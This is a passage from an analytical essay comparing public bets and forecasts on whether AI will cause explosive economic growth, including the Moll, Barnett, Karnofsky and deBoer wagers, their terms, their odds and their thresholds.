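Such a gap can last even when both groups see the same evidence. Suppose that evidence is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, someone who started at 25% should move to 50%, but someone who started at 2.5% should move only to about 7%. The second person would need evidence 39 times as likely if explosive growth is coming to reach 50%.

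The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu suggests that starting beliefs depend on which period of history people consider. Clancy looked at more than a century of American growth near 2% a year, during which electricity and computers hardly changed the growth rate. Besiroglu looked back ten thousand years and saw growth speed up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution. They describe the same history over different periods, neither of which includes anything much like AGI.

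### The Moll bet

A bet is more useful than most forecasts because the two sides have to agree on a test. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets the terms of a wager that Ben Moll arranged on X in August. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure from a year or more earlier. That side stakes $1 for every $4 its opponents stake, so it breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20% (0.2 × $4 = 0.8 × $1).

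In August there were three separate bets. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gave different details, taken from the economist Arnold Kling. In that account, Moll would pay $80,000 if he lost and receive $20,000 if he won, with MacAskill and Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson against them. The test and the odds are the same in both accounts. Patel may have joined on the same terms as MacAskill, which would explain why Moll's stake doubled, but this is a guess, and the November figures are second-hand.

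The rule about the previous peak is there to exclude recoveries from recessions. In the table, output per person peaks at 100.

| | Previous peak | A year ago | Now | Growth over the year | Growth over the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, then recovery | 100 | 85 | 99 | 16.5% | −1% |
| Recession, then boom | 100 | 90 | 112 | 24.4% | 12% |
| Boom with no recession | 100 | 100 | 115 | 15% | 15% |

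In the recovery, annual growth exceeds 15% even though people are slightly poorer than they were at the peak. Under a simple test of annual growth, the fast-growth side would have won because of a slump. Under the actual rule, only the boom in the last row counts.

The odds are only a rough guide to what each side believes, because a dollar matters less to someone who has become much richer. Payments are adjusted for consumer price inflation, but not for this effect. If MacAskill's side would be 50% richer in a world of explosive growth, and each doubling of income adds equally to well-being, the $4 prize would be worth only about $2.67 to that side, which would then need a 27% chance of winning to break even. The effect matters less for MacAskill because his winnings would go to charity.

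The bigger limitation is that 15% is a very high threshold. Moll would still win if income per person grew by 8% a year from 2027, which would make Americans 71% richer by the end of 2033. He would also win if it grew by 12%, in the middle of Amodei's range. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where GDP grows by 15.4% in 2030, growth per person would be about 14.9% if the population grew by 0.4%. That is between 14.5% and 15.5%, where the terms require both sides to wait for the government's third estimate.

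### Longer bets and broader tests

Matthew Barnett, one of GATE's developers, made two bets in 2023 on faster growth over a longer period. *Explosive Growth Bet*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, gives the terms. Barnett wins his bet with Ted Sanders if, in any year before 2043, the world's real output or primary energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30%. His bet with Caplan covers only output. Both bets have 4:1 odds, as Moll's does, but the stakes are in shares of large American companies because, Caplan says, $2,000 would be trivial in the world Barnett expects.

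Caplan mainly argues that world output can't "more than double in a year" when builders wait a decade for permits. But Barnett's bet requires a rise of only 30%, though that would still be enormous.

The energy test avoids the problem of valuing new products, but AI could do an enormous amount of cognitive work without coming close to meeting it. The world uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, so a 30% jump means about 6 terawatts, more than eighty times what Cunningham's 100 million AI workers would need, not counting cooling. If data centers and robot factories did use that much, Barnett would win the bet even if people were no better off.

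Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, chose to bet on the level of world output instead of its yearly growth. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay him $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000, so he breaks even if the chance of either outcome occurring is one in six. The lower threshold covers a catastrophe caused by AI, but a nuclear war would count too.

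Caplan has promised to include production that official statistics miss, such as things AI systems build in space for their own purposes. This deals with many of GDP's measurement problems, but it also requires Caplan, who stands to lose $5,000, to judge what is plausible.

The blogger Freddie deBoer offered the writer Scott Alexander a bet with a much earlier deadline, 14 February 2029. The Manifold market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists seventeen conditions for a "normal economy", and deBoer wins only if all of them hold. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and real GDP must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. That month, users of Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, gave deBoer a 60% chance of winning under these terms. If the conditions were independent and equally likely, each would have a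 97% chance of holding.

Most of the ranges in deBoer's bet with Alexander are so wide that the economy could be in a depression and still count as normal. But deBoer also loses if any one occupational category loses half its jobs, and he did not say how narrow a category may be. If interpreters count as a category, Alexander could win because of AI that is far short of AGI.

To compare the tests, suppose that US and world output both grow by 8% a year from the start of 2027, and that all of the growth comes from higher output per hour.

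| Bet | Deadline | Evidence of fast change | Would 8% growth be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moll | End of 2033 | US output per person 15% above its earlier peak | No |
| Barnett and Sanders | Start of 2043 | World output or energy use up by more than 30% in a year | No, unless energy use jumps |
| Barnett and Caplan | Start of 2043 | World output up by more than 30% in a year | No |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | End of 2044 | World output four times, or half, its 2024 level | Yes |
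| deBoer's offer | February 2029 | Any of seventeen conditions fails | Narrowly not |

Karnofsky would win because 8% growth compounds to more than a fourfold increase by 2044. If the faster growth began a year or two later, he would probably lose. DeBoer's limits on productivity growth are 8% in any one year and 20% over three years. Growth of about 2% in 2026 and 8% in each of the next two years would total 19%, just within the three-year limit, but a single year at 9% would exceed the one-year limit.

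Nearly all of these tests would miss AGI if it came without explosive growth. If the median economist in the survey is right that growth will be about 3.5% long after AI has overtaken people at most tasks, the economy will look normal on every test of output and productivity in the table. Only deBoer's conditions on jobs, wages and inequality might detect AGI.

### What anyone can check before 2030

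Some forecasts about AI itself will be easy to check by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

The long bets can end before 2030 only if the fast-growth side wins. If that side loses, Moll collects in early 2034 and Caplan in the 2040s. Each year of ordinary growth should make a win for Moll somewhat more likely, but many people who expect explosive growth don't expect it before the 2030s, so a few such years would not prove them wrong.

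The smallest forecasts are too small to check against national statistics. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 percentage points a year is far below the normal variation in productivity growth. Goldman Sachs' economists forecast 1.5 points a year, which would eventually be large enough to notice, but they expect it over the ten years after widespread adoption and did not say when those years would begin.

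The economist Gad Levanon has made a forecast that is easier to test. He expects American growth to average 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes. Growth near 2% through the end of 2029 without a recession would be strong evidence against his forecast. Growth of 3.5% would be evidence against the official projections, but it would not show that AGI, or even AI, was the cause.

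The survey's forecasts for 2025–2029 can be checked in early 2030. If growth averages 2.3% in the first two years, it must average about 2.6% over the remaining three to reach the economists' overall forecast of 2.5%, and 4% to reach their forecast for rapid progress. Growth of 2.6% would be hard to distinguish from the official projections, while three years at 4% would be easy to see. But the forecast for rapid progress applies only if AI progresses that fast. If it doesn't, growth of 2.5% won't test what economists believe AGI would do.
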